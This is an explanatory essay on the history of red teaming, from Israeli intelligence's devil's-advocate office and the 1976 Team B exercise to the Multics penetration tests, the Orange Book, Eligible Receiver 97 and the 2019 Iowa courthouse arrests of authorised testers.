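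According to Kuperwasser, the office writes papers that oppose the analysis departments' assessments and examines sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Its members are experienced officers whom the analysts respect. Their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and to all major decision makers, so a department head who dislikes a memo can't block it.

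Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise analysts for writing these memos, yet analysts seldom write them. He suggests that the official assessment may already include their opinions. They may also think that a memo would be pointless. Kuperwasser ran the research division for five years, so he knew these arrangements well, but dissenting analysts might have hesitated to annoy him.

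None of this shows how often the office changed an assessment. The Cipher Brief argues that, even with the office, Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning its assumptions before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

The office Kuperwasser describes has a permanent staff, chosen for the task, who criticise assessments regularly without waiting for a unanimous vote. Many people know the office only through the story of the "tenth man" in the film *World War Z* (2013). In the film, an Israeli intelligence chief explains that after 1973 his colleagues adopted a rule that if nine of them look at the same information and agree, the tenth must assume they are wrong and investigate. Unlike a permanent staff, a tenth man who takes on the role at the end of a meeting has neither the time nor the preparation to build a serious case.

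### The making of Team B

The best-documented case of an agency arguing against itself is American. Each year, the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces, a joint assessment for the president. In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought these estimates had underestimated the growth of the Soviet arsenal.

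The board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, who then headed the intelligence community, persuaded the board to first study an estimate already in progress, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The board did so, found weaknesses and proposed the experiment again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

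According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, one of the three outside panels studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet air defences, and the third studied what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. "Team B" usually means this third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general, as well as Paul Wolfowitz and Paul Nitze, who both had long careers in defence policy.

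The board helped select Team B's members, and the selection was openly one-sided. The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that they were known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They were to decide whether the data could support a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the estimates suggested. They had twelve weeks, which the report calls insufficient.

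Both sides had access to the same intelligence, but the contest was uneven in other ways. Team A, the government analysts, had to write a complete estimate that covered many more questions than the panels did. Its members came from civilian and military agencies and disagreed among themselves. The two sides drafted separately and then met for three formal confrontations. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to these meetings to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

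### What Team B concluded

Team B's main criticism was that the estimates suffered from mirror imaging. American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted missiles mainly to deter an attack. Satellites and listening posts supplied excellent data on the number of Soviet missiles but little on their purpose, and analysts filled the gap with American assumptions. Team B wanted more weight on "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military doctrine and political writing.

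From that evidence it concluded that the Soviet leaders sought world domination and superiority in every branch of the armed forces, and seemed to believe that they could fight and win a nuclear war. It pointed to hardened command posts and a civil defence programme that it estimated at about a billion dollars a year, and argued that a country that accepted mutual destruction would not spend so much on surviving. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

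Team B's report inferred Soviet intentions from hardware, as its discussion of the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, shows. The intelligence estimates usually described the Backfire as a weapon against Europe and China. Most agencies put its radius at about 2,800 miles, but a recent CIA analysis had cut this to around 2,000. Team B replied that this disagreement mattered little, because every Backfire that American intelligence had seen could refuel in the air. The United States itself planned to use a bomber with a shorter range, the FB-111, against Soviet targets by refuelling it on the way. The report fairly set out the evidence against its view, including a shortage of Soviet tanker aircraft and very little practice in refuelling. But it also forecast that perhaps 500 Backfires would have been built by early 1984, which would seem too many for nearby targets alone. The Soviet Union actually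 had about 235 that year.

Team B's reasoning about submarines was weaker. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets were spending heavily on research into new ways of detecting submarines, and found it hard to understand why no working system had appeared. It wrote that they might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, both finding a system and failing to find one would confirm the threat. Team B's more limited claim, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, was better supported, because American experts poorly understood some of the technology involved.

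### What later evidence showed

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) summarises interviews that the research firm BDM conducted for the US government after the Cold War. The Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and believed it had to avoid one. A 1968 study by the Soviet defence ministry showed that the Soviet Union could not win such a war even if it struck first. Official ideology held that the country could survive, but nobody in the leadership believed this.

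The leaders thought this but still built large numbers of weapons. BDM's study attributes much of the growth to the Soviet defence industry, which had more influence over production than the generals did. American analysts missed this, and so exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were. The interviewees also described real fear. According to History News Network, the Soviets felt insecure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. Team B had criticised the estimates for taking this sort of insecurity too seriously.

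Retired officials have reasons to present their old employer as peaceful, so their word alone would not be enough. The 1968 study is harder to dismiss, and it also suggests why soft evidence misled Team B. Pipes (1986), the panel's leader, stressed in *Team B*, his defence of the exercise, that Soviet military journals discussed how to win a nuclear war but ignored mutual destruction. But officers are supposed to plan for victory, and censored journals were unlikely to print doubts that contradicted the official ideology.

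In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. That verdict is harsh on Team B's complaint about the record of past estimates, because the estimators had failed to foresee the Soviet missile build-up. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles, but by 1971 it had some 1,450, more than the United States. Team B did, however, misread the reasons for the build-up.

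### The dispute over a one-sided panel

The Senate committee approved of letting outsiders challenge the estimates but thought the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" its result. It wanted future panels to represent a broad range of opinion.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had doubted them. He added that a similar experiment in 1962 would have needed sceptics about the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. According to Garthoff, the agencies estimated in December 1957 that the Soviets might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

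Moynihan's example also shows why it is hard to choose a one-sided panel. The agencies had greatly overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and then underestimated them in the 1960s. A panel of pessimists would have made the first error worse and might have corrected the second. Whoever picks the panel has to know in advance which way the official view is wrong, which is largely what the panel is supposed to find out.

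Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right. He said nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He had a point, although applying his test today lends little support to Team B's central claim about what Soviet leaders believed. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, and that accuracy had never been the aim. He also thought the normal process already allowed agencies to dissent. Wallop answered that this process had long confined their dissents to little footnotes.

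Supporters still find the criticisms useful. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and argued that American assessments of adversaries still have some of the same faults.

All sides said less about the two technical panels, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered them the most rewarding part of the experiment. Their insiders and outsiders gave ground to each other, probably because they argued about questions such as a missile's accuracy, which a better calculation or another test record could settle. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official quoted by Militarist Monitor, thought it should have been self-evident that an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives could not produce useful results. That goes too far, since someone has to judge an adversary's aims. But the better debater is more likely to win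 an argument about aims than one about technical questions. Word of the debate over Soviet aims also reached the newspapers, in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided form.

### The Red Cell and the law of 2004

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, tried a much less formal arrangement. He created a small group, called the Red Cell, to think about threats in ways that the regular analysts might not. (It had no connection with Richard Marcinko's Navy unit.) The group's members wrote short, speculative papers, often about a possibility that no other office was assigned to consider, and they did not have to produce an agreed estimate.

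In 2010, WikiLeaks published one of these papers, about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism" because some Americans had gone abroad to commit attacks. According to the paper, other governments might then become less willing to help the United States detain and transfer suspects. The paper did not predict that this would happen, so events could hardly prove it right or wrong. It could still help a reader notice that American policy relied on other countries not demanding the same help in return.

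Congress made the practice a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which followed the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It required the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct alternative analysis, commonly called "red-team analysis". However, they had to do so only "as appropriate", which left them considerable freedom to decide when a conclusion needed a challenge.

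### Four ways to challenge an assessment

The CIA's training school turned such methods into instructions for ordinary analysts in *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the US government made public in 2009. Four of its techniques involve some kind of challenge, and the Israeli problem of 1973 can illustrate all four.

In *devil's advocacy*, one or more analysts build the best possible case against a single, strongly held view. Suppose the view is that the Egyptian troops near the canal are on exercise. The advocate looks for the assumptions behind this view, checks the evidence for them and writes the strongest argument that the troops are about to attack.

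*Team A/Team B* suits questions on which experts already disagree. Using the same reports, one group argues that they point to an exercise and another that they point to war. The groups then debate in front of colleagues, who judge the arguments. The technique is named after the events of 1976 but is a fairer contest, because each team defends one position and neither has to write a full estimate at the same time.

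*Red team analysis* has a narrower meaning in the primer than in the law. In the primer, a group tries to think as a particular adversary would, with his culture, experience and pressures, and may write in the first person as if advising him. An Israeli group in the position of Egypt's general staff might have asked how to regain some land without control of the air. This is the technique that deals most directly with mirror imaging, but a group that knows little about Egypt will only restate its own opinions in a more convincing form.

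*High-impact, low-probability analysis* starts by supposing that an unlikely but disastrous event has happened. Analysts work out plausible ways it could have come about and list signs that would show each was under way. They can then say what to watch for in case Egypt attacks, without having to persuade anyone that it will.

### Do the techniques work?

Most experiments on devil's advocacy took place in laboratories and business schools. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled the results of studies in which people received an expert's recommendation before making a decision. Those who also received a devil's advocate's critique generally did better than those who received only the recommendation. In other versions, people received two opposing plans based on contrary assumptions, a format closer to Team A/Team B. Evidence on whether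 this helped was inconclusive.

An assigned critic may still be a poor substitute for a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. It tested several versions of the role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter led the others to more and better ideas than any of the advocates did. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. It's easier to answer a critic without wondering whether he is right if you know he is only doing a job.

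These results should worry an agency that relies on a permanent devil's advocate. They suggest that the Israeli "different opinion" memo, which gives a sincere dissenter a way to be heard, might be more useful than the office's papers if analysts used it. But the experiments measured how well a group thought about a problem, not whether it correctly judged a foreign government, and Team B showed that sincere dissenters can still misjudge one.

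Researchers have rarely tested such techniques on working intelligence analysts. One exception is a study of the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a widely taught method in which the analyst lists the possible explanations and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 British analysts a problem with a known correct answer. Those who had just learned the method and used it were slightly less accurate than those who worked as they liked. When the researchers applied a statistical correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent. The study shows that a method can look rigorous and have the support of experienced trainers without improving anyone's judgement, though it doesn't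 show that devil's advocacy would fail a similar test.

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and colleagues (2018) argue that these techniques can do harm because their designers usually assume that a bias runs in one direction, for instance that analysts are too sure of themselves. People can err either way, and a technique that pushes everyone towards doubt will worsen the judgement of those who already doubt too much. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but tended to give probabilities that were too cautious. A devil's advocate who persuaded them to hedge further would have made their forecasts worse.

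## How did breaking into computers become a way to test them?

The US Defense Department began testing computers by trying to break into them around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Such a test can give a clearer result than an argument about Soviet aims, because the attacker either reads the forbidden file or fails to.

Before time-sharing, computers usually ran one job at a time. Operators could lock the machine in a guarded room, and between jobs they could clear its memory and remove the tapes. A time-sharing computer serves many people at distant terminals by switching rapidly between their programs, so it holds several users' programs and data at once. Only the operating system, the software that manages the computer's resources, keeps them apart. If it lets a program run by someone without clearance read a Top Secret file, guarding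 the room does not prevent the breach.

### The Ware and Anderson reports

The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) was the first official attempt to set out the problem. It is usually called the Ware report after Willis Ware of RAND, who chaired the task force. The task force thought that existing technology could protect a system if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but it did not think any system could safely also serve uncleared users on ordinary telephone lines.

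The danger also depended on what users could do. A user who could only choose from ready-made queries had few ways to attack, but one who could write programs might be able to use them to bypass the machine's controls. The Defense Science Board task force considered unforeseen loopholes the most serious software risk, and warned that an attacker could search for them deliberately. Designers could not find them all first, because an operating system was already too large to test under every combination of circumstances. The task force wanted a secure system to keep testing itself, partly by trying to violate its own safeguards.

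*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of an Air Force panel that worried most about the *malicious user*, a person with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. Commercial designers had dismissed this threat as unrealistic, so they designed their controls to contain accidents. The Air Force avoided the risk by running separate computers for separate work, scheduling secret jobs at night and clearing every user to the highest level. The panel estimated that these measures cost about $100 million a year.

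By then several tiger teams, groups hired to break into a computer system as a test, had attacked both standard commercial systems and ones modified to be secure. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded. According to Anderson, someone who knew a typical system could find and exploit a flaw in a month or less, for under $3,000 including computer time. Tiger teams are at least two decades older than the 1990s date given in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

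The panel also described one large system whose owner tried to repair it after a successful attack. The repairs required more than 250 changes to the operating system and, with testing, took 10 to 15 man-years. A second team then broke in with less than one man-week of effort.

### The attack on Multics

Multics was a harder target because security had been one of its designers' main goals since they began work in 1965. They were building a time-sharing system for users who might have conflicting interests. The Air Force wanted to use Multics at the Pentagon for people with Secret and Top Secret clearances, and it proposed a project to strengthen the system. Honeywell, the manufacturer, replied that Multics was already secure enough, and two Air Force officers then set out to show that it wasn't.

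Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, describe attacks on the Honeywell 645, the computer that then ran Multics. The officers rehearsed on an Air Force machine and then attacked the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, but in their later account, Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, they insist that they used no privileged accounts on the MIT system, where any user could read the source code. They bought computer time under contracts that allowed security testing, kept their attack programs encrypted and held back publication until the flaws they described had been repaired. (Professional testers later turned precautions of this kind into standard rules.)

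Multics arranges programs in eight concentric rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. When a user's program requests a service from ring 0, it supplies an address for the result. Ring 0 can write anywhere, so it first has to check that the user may write to that address. The officers found that they could supply an address that changed each time the computer looked it up, so that ring 0 checked a permitted location and then wrote to a forbidden one.

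Another flaw came from an attempt to make Multics faster. A routine called the signaller reported errors, such as division by zero, to users' programs. It ran in *master mode*, in which the processor does not check access rights, and by convention such code belonged in ring 0. Moving in and out of ring 0 was slow, so the designers put the signaller in the user's own ring. They thought this was safe because a program could enter the signaller only at its first instruction, where the signaller checked the request. If the request was invalid, the signaller jumped to a routine that crashed the system. But it found that routine through a register, a small store inside the processor, whose contents the user could change. An attacker could therefore make an invalid request and send the processor to almost any instruction, still in master mode.

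The same few lines of code contained another mistake. They saved the processor's registers to a place in memory that another register pointed to. The designers had originally locked this register so that users could not change it, but unlocked it because the lock got in the way of people writing programming languages. They then began searching ring 0 for code that still relied on the lock, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that the designers had missed some. The signaller still relied on the lock, which let Karger and Schell use it to write into protected memory.

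In June 1972 the officers crashed the machine by jumping to the wrong instruction, because their program listing was out of date. The maintenance staff, who didn't know about the attack, blamed a disk error. In October a typing mistake crashed the MIT system.

By the time the report appeared, Honeywell had replaced the 645 with a new machine, the 6180, which enforced the rings in hardware. This blocked the earlier attacks, but a quick look at the new software revealed several other flaws. The 645 had kept a separate table of access rights for each ring. When the designers merged these tables for the 6180, they accidentally gave ordinary users a second route to routines reserved for administrators. The officers found, confirmed and exploited this flaw in less than five man-hours.

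"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" concluded that Multics was significantly better than other systems of its day and could serve Secret and Top Secret users together in a benign setting, but that nobody could certify it for open use.

### Trap doors

A trap door is a hidden way past a system's controls. Programmers sometimes leave one during development to make changes easier, intending to close it later. An enemy agent could also plant one.

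Karger and Schell wanted to know whether a manufacturer would notice a trap door planted in its software. They put one in the development system at MIT where programmers prepared Multics for the 6180, and later confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. It was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Their report hinted at the trap door, but Karger and Schell say nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. A history by Multicians, a website about Multics, states that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. This contradicts Karger and Schell's account, which is much more specific.

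Ordinary testing would probably miss a well-made trap door, which opens only when given a key. If the key were a single 36-bit word, the word size Multics used, a tester guessing at random would have one chance in about 69 billion on each try, and the system would behave normally after every wrong guess.

One defence is to throw away the manufacturer's finished program and build a new one from the source code, the text that programmers write. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply that text. But another program, the compiler, translates the text into machine instructions, and Karger and Schell pointed out that someone could tamper with the compiler. The altered compiler would insert a trap door whenever it translated the operating system, and would copy its own alteration into the new compiler whenever it translated the compiler's source code. Someone could then check every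 line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was the Multics report.

Anderson's panel had admitted there was no evidence that anyone had planted trap doors in commercial software. Air Force officers planted the one in the Multics experiment, so it wasn't evidence of a real attack, but the experiment showed that a manufacturer could deliver a trap door to the Pentagon without noticing.

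### The flaw hypothesis method

Richard Linde of the System Development Corporation, an American software company, published a general procedure for such attacks in 1975, called the *flaw hypothesis method*. It has four steps. The unlocked register in Multics illustrates each of them, although Karger and Schell did that work before Linde's paper appeared.

1. **Study the system.** The testers read manuals, program listings and the history of the design until they know how the controls should work and what they take for granted. Here they learn that the designers once locked a register, later unlocked it and never finished looking for code that needed the lock.
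2. **Propose flaws.** They write down places where the controls might fail, and rank them by how likely each is and how much an attacker would gain from it. One entry reads: some privileged code still trusts the register.
3. **Test them.** They check the most promising entries, first by reading the code and then, if necessary, by running an attack. The signaller turns out to trust the register, and a test shows that a user can exploit this.
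4. **Generalise.** They ask what kind of mistake the flaw is an example of, and where else the designers may have made it. Both of the signaller's flaws arose because privileged code trusted a value that the user could set. The testers can now search for other code that does so, which takes them back to the second step with better guesses.

The method made break-ins less dependent on luck, and it let testers report the flaws they had ruled out as well as the holes they had found. If they test 50 hypotheses and all are wrong, they have ruled out 50 flaws. The method still relies on the testers' imagination, because a flaw that nobody thinks of doesn't get tested.

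The system's owner can easily ignore the last step. MIT fixed the shifting-address flaw in February 1973 by banning the feature that made addresses change. Karger and Schell note that this solved the specific problem but not the general one of checking what users supply.

### What a failed attack proves

In the Multics report, Karger and Schell wrote that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist "but cannot prove their non-existence". A team may fail because it is unskilled, runs out of time or looks in the wrong place. Anderson drew the stronger conclusion that after a failed attack the security of the system is "unknown". That goes a little too far, because repeated failures by good teams should count as some evidence that a system is secure. But nobody at the time could say how much, and no tiger team known to the panel had yet failed.

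The argument against repairing flaws one at a time, which critics came to call "penetrate and patch", depends on systems having many flaws or repairs adding new ones, because testers could eventually find and fix a small number. The panel thought existing systems had many flaws and that nobody could tell how many remained. A repair is also new code, which can contain new mistakes. The panel estimated that repairing the known flaws in a system cost about $500,000 and raised the cost of a successful attack from $3,000 to $8,000. The actual increase may have been smaller, given how quickly the second team broke into the repaired system.

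These are rough guesses by people who were seeking funding to do something else. They also apply only to a determined attacker with time to look for a new flaw. A patch works well against someone who only knows how to use an old flaw.

Fixing flaws can also make people too confident. In September 1973 a Honeywell press release said that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that all of them had been fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. According to Karger and Schell, this was false. By February 1974 MIT's list of known but unfixed security holes in Multics was in its sixth edition, according to *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which Saltzer (1974) wrote for his colleagues.

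### A small kernel and a written policy

Anderson's panel wanted designers to start with an exact statement of who may do what. Imagine a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists what is allowed, such as reading or writing. A *reference monitor* checks every attempt to use anything in the machine against this table. Anderson set three conditions for it:

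- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system calls on it every time, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The software part of such a monitor is called the *security kernel*. GCOS, an operating system the panel examined, failed the second condition because it suspended a basic memory check while working on a user's behalf. It failed the third because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

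The policy can be quite short. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, expressed the military's policy mathematically. Its first main rule forbids users to read anything above their clearance. Its second forbids a program that is reading Top Secret files to write to a less secret one. The second rule is needed because an analyst may unknowingly run a program that an enemy has tampered with. The program could read whatever the analyst can, but could not copy it anywhere the enemy could look.

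With a kernel and a policy, reviewers can ask whether the code obeys the rules, and they may be able to answer by reasoning about every case rather than inferring security from failed attacks. The guarantee is limited to what the policy covers. Anderson notes that the approach assumes the system has identified its users correctly, the hardware works and nobody is tapping the lines. The people who write the kernel, and the compiler they use, must also be trustworthy.

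The Air Force, Honeywell, MIT and MITRE began designing a kernel for Multics. But in August 1976 the Air Force command in charge ended all its computer security work, and nobody ever rebuilt Multics around a kernel.

### The Orange Book

Many of the ideas survived in the Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The department first published it in 1983 and made it a standard in 1985. It sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

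Penetration testing was one requirement among several. To reach B2, a system had to be "relatively resistant to penetration", but it also needed a formal model of its security policy, labels showing how secret each file was, and records of what users did. Evaluators examined the system's structure and looked for covert channels, which are indirect ways to leak information. For example, one program can slow the machine down in a pattern that another program can read. At A1, the designers had to use formal methods to show that the specification matched the policy. Karger and Schell say their compiler trap door was the reason for another A1 rule, which required developers to build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler.

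Testers could therefore keep a system out of a class by breaking into it, but a system did not qualify just because they failed to break in. A strengthened version of Multics, which still had no kernel, reached class B2 in 1985.

### Why industry kept patching

Most manufacturers never built a system of the highest class, partly because of the cost. Anderson's panel thought that redesigning an operating system would probably cost more than $10 million, whereas a company could fix a single flaw cheaply and leave its customers' programs alone. According to Karger and Schell, vendors said that buyers would not pay for strong security, and buyers said that no mainstream product had offered it. Both could be telling the truth, since buyers can easily compare the speed of two computers but can't see which has fewer undiscovered flaws.

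Manufacturers that did add strong security controls usually sold them as an option. Programmers then wrote applications without considering the controls, and some did not know they existed. Honeywell included the controls in every copy of Multics, so its application writers had to make their programs work with them. The spread of small computers made things worse. Developers thought a machine with one user had little need for security, but people later connected those machines to the internet.

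By 2002 Karger and Schell thought that ordinary systems were less secure than Multics had been. They weren't neutral, since Schell had helped design one of the kernels they cited as proof that more secure systems could be built. They called authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding a trap door that opens only to a secret key, but accepted that it could find other kinds of flaw so that they could be repaired. By then Karger worked at an IBM laboratory that did such hacking.

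## What rules did computer security agree on for authorised attacks?

In June 1997 the US Defense Department let a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, break into the department's networks. The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, was the department's first large unannounced test of this kind. Getting permission took much longer than the attack, and the conditions attached to that permission resemble the rules commercial testers now follow.

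### Eligible Receiver 97

Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, credits the idea to the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, who spent a year getting approval. The Pentagon's chief lawyer doubted that anyone could legally hack military computers, even as a test. The NSA's lawyers pointed to a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests if the defence secretary consented in writing, which he did.

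The lawyers' one restriction was that the team of about 25 could use only commercially available equipment and software, not the agency's secret tools. According to National Academies Press' *Information Systems Security*, the team also received no inside information. It was therefore weaker than a hostile intelligence service might be, but its success was harder to dismiss because other attackers could get the same tools.

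In the scenario, hackers working for North Korea and Iran attacked power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities and on Oahu, Hawaii. The players only simulated those attacks, but the attack on military networks was real. According to declassified documents described in *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), the exercise also included physical attacks, in which role-players hijacked a ship and took hostages.

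The red team studied its targets for three and a half months. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but it was over in four days. Many computers had no password, and others had passwords such as "12345". The intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs had the best-protected server, so a team member phoned their office, claimed to be from the Pentagon's computer department and asked for the password. The person who answered gave it to him. The team only left a marker on some systems, but it deleted files and altered messages on others. Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the entire defence network. The Joint Chiefs' own briefing, *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, claims only "many computer systems", which seems more likely.

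The defenders' response was as worrying as the passwords. On the first day, the team got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war, and most of the officers who ran its servers didn't notice. In Kaplan's account, the only person in the department who responded effectively was a technical officer in a Marine unit, who saw something odd and took his server offline. At the debriefing, the deputy defence secretary asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew.

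In February 1998 real intruders entered the department's computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Officials considered whether the attack was linked to possible operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, because the department still had no effective way to warn of an attack. That December the department created its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to this command, though the February intrusion probably contributed too.

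### Penetration tests and red team operations

The tiger teams of the 1970s mainly tested whether an attacker could get in. Eligible Receiver also tested whether anyone would notice and what they would do. Security firms now usually sell these two kinds of test as separate services. A penetration test examines a known target and produces a list of its flaws. In a red team operation, the team has a goal, such as reaching the payroll system, and may take any permitted route to it. Only a few people know about the operation in advance, so it also tests detection and response.

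The Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), which sets out the NSA's view, matches each kind of test to the permission it needs. An *assessment* reviews policies and procedures and needs no legal authority. An *evaluation* looks for every technical weakness, whoever might exploit it, and needs approval from the NSA's lawyers. *Red teaming* imitates an opponent, often without notice, and needs the defence secretary's approval. The paper also argues that only the NSA could do red teaming for the department, but that claim deserves some suspicion because the agency was asking for the leading role at the time.

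Suppose a company's network has 40 flaws. A penetration tester who works openly with the computer staff might find 30 of them in two weeks. A red team trying to get into the payroll may need only three, and has no reason to look for the rest. But if it spends six weeks inside the network unnoticed, the company learns that its monitoring doesn't work, which it would not have learned from the list of 30 flaws. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of NIST's testing guide, describes the same trade-off between overt and covert tests. Covert tests show everyday security more accurately, but they cost more, carry more risk and leave some flaws and controls unexamined.

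People use both terms loosely. The test at the port had features of each, since it targeted a named database but the computer staff didn't know about the test.

### Who may give permission?

Written authorisation distinguishes a tester from a burglar, even when both do the same things to a door. It is usually a signed contract that states the scope of the test, including which buildings, networks and dates it covers. Testers who enter buildings also carry a letter with the phone numbers of people who can vouch for them. These documents depend on the signer having the right to give permission, which was disputed in Iowa.

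The Iowa Judicial Branch had hired the security company Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract let testers impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Coalfire testers Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn found a door of the Dallas County courthouse unlocked. They closed it so that it locked, then opened the latch with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

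The deputies read the letter, phoned some of the people on it and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and thought that using a tool on the door broke the rule against forcing doors. One person on the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for a physical break-in. Leonard had the men jailed on burglary charges, and they spent most of a day there. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

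The dispute was partly about who controlled the courthouse. The county had offices there and the sheriff provided its security, but nobody had told the county about the test. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard claimed only he could authorise such work. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this for the 2019 contract. Coalfire drafted that contract from the 2015 documents, and none of the courts' lawyers reviewed it.

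The two sides also disagreed about whether the courts had authorised after-hours testing. The contract required the courts' approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and officials knew of no request for that approval. According to the testers' account, *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the courts had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm that investigated for the courts found the contract ambiguous and saw no ill intent on either side.

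Coalfire's chief executive said the client had not wanted the company to warn local police. Surprise was a reasonable aim, but telling only the sheriff would have affected the test very little, because his deputies could still have responded to the alarm without knowing about the test.

The chief justice responded by banning testers from breaking in or entering after hours. He also required a lawyer to review every contract and court administrators to consult local officials. The review and consultation address what went wrong, but the ban removes the most realistic part of the test, since burglars can break in at any hour. In January 2026 Dallas County agreed to pay the testers $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the state could authorise entry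 to the county's building. *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals*, a post on the trade blog Breached.Company, quotes the current county attorney as promising to prosecute if the situation arises again.

### From the plan to the retest

The *rules of engagement* govern what testers do within the scope. They address the risk that a permitted attack causes unintended damage, as when the Air Force officers who attacked Multics crashed MIT's system with a typing mistake. The rules may exclude attacks that overload a system, or restrict tests to quiet hours or to a copy of the system. They also cover what happens to the data that testers collect. NIST's guide includes a template for such rules.

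A *threat model* built on known attackers keeps testers from simply choosing the attacks they most enjoy. A supermarket, for example, has more reason to fear criminals who lock up its files for ransom than to fear a foreign navy. By copying those criminals' methods, testers can show whether the supermarket would detect such an attack before it reached the files.

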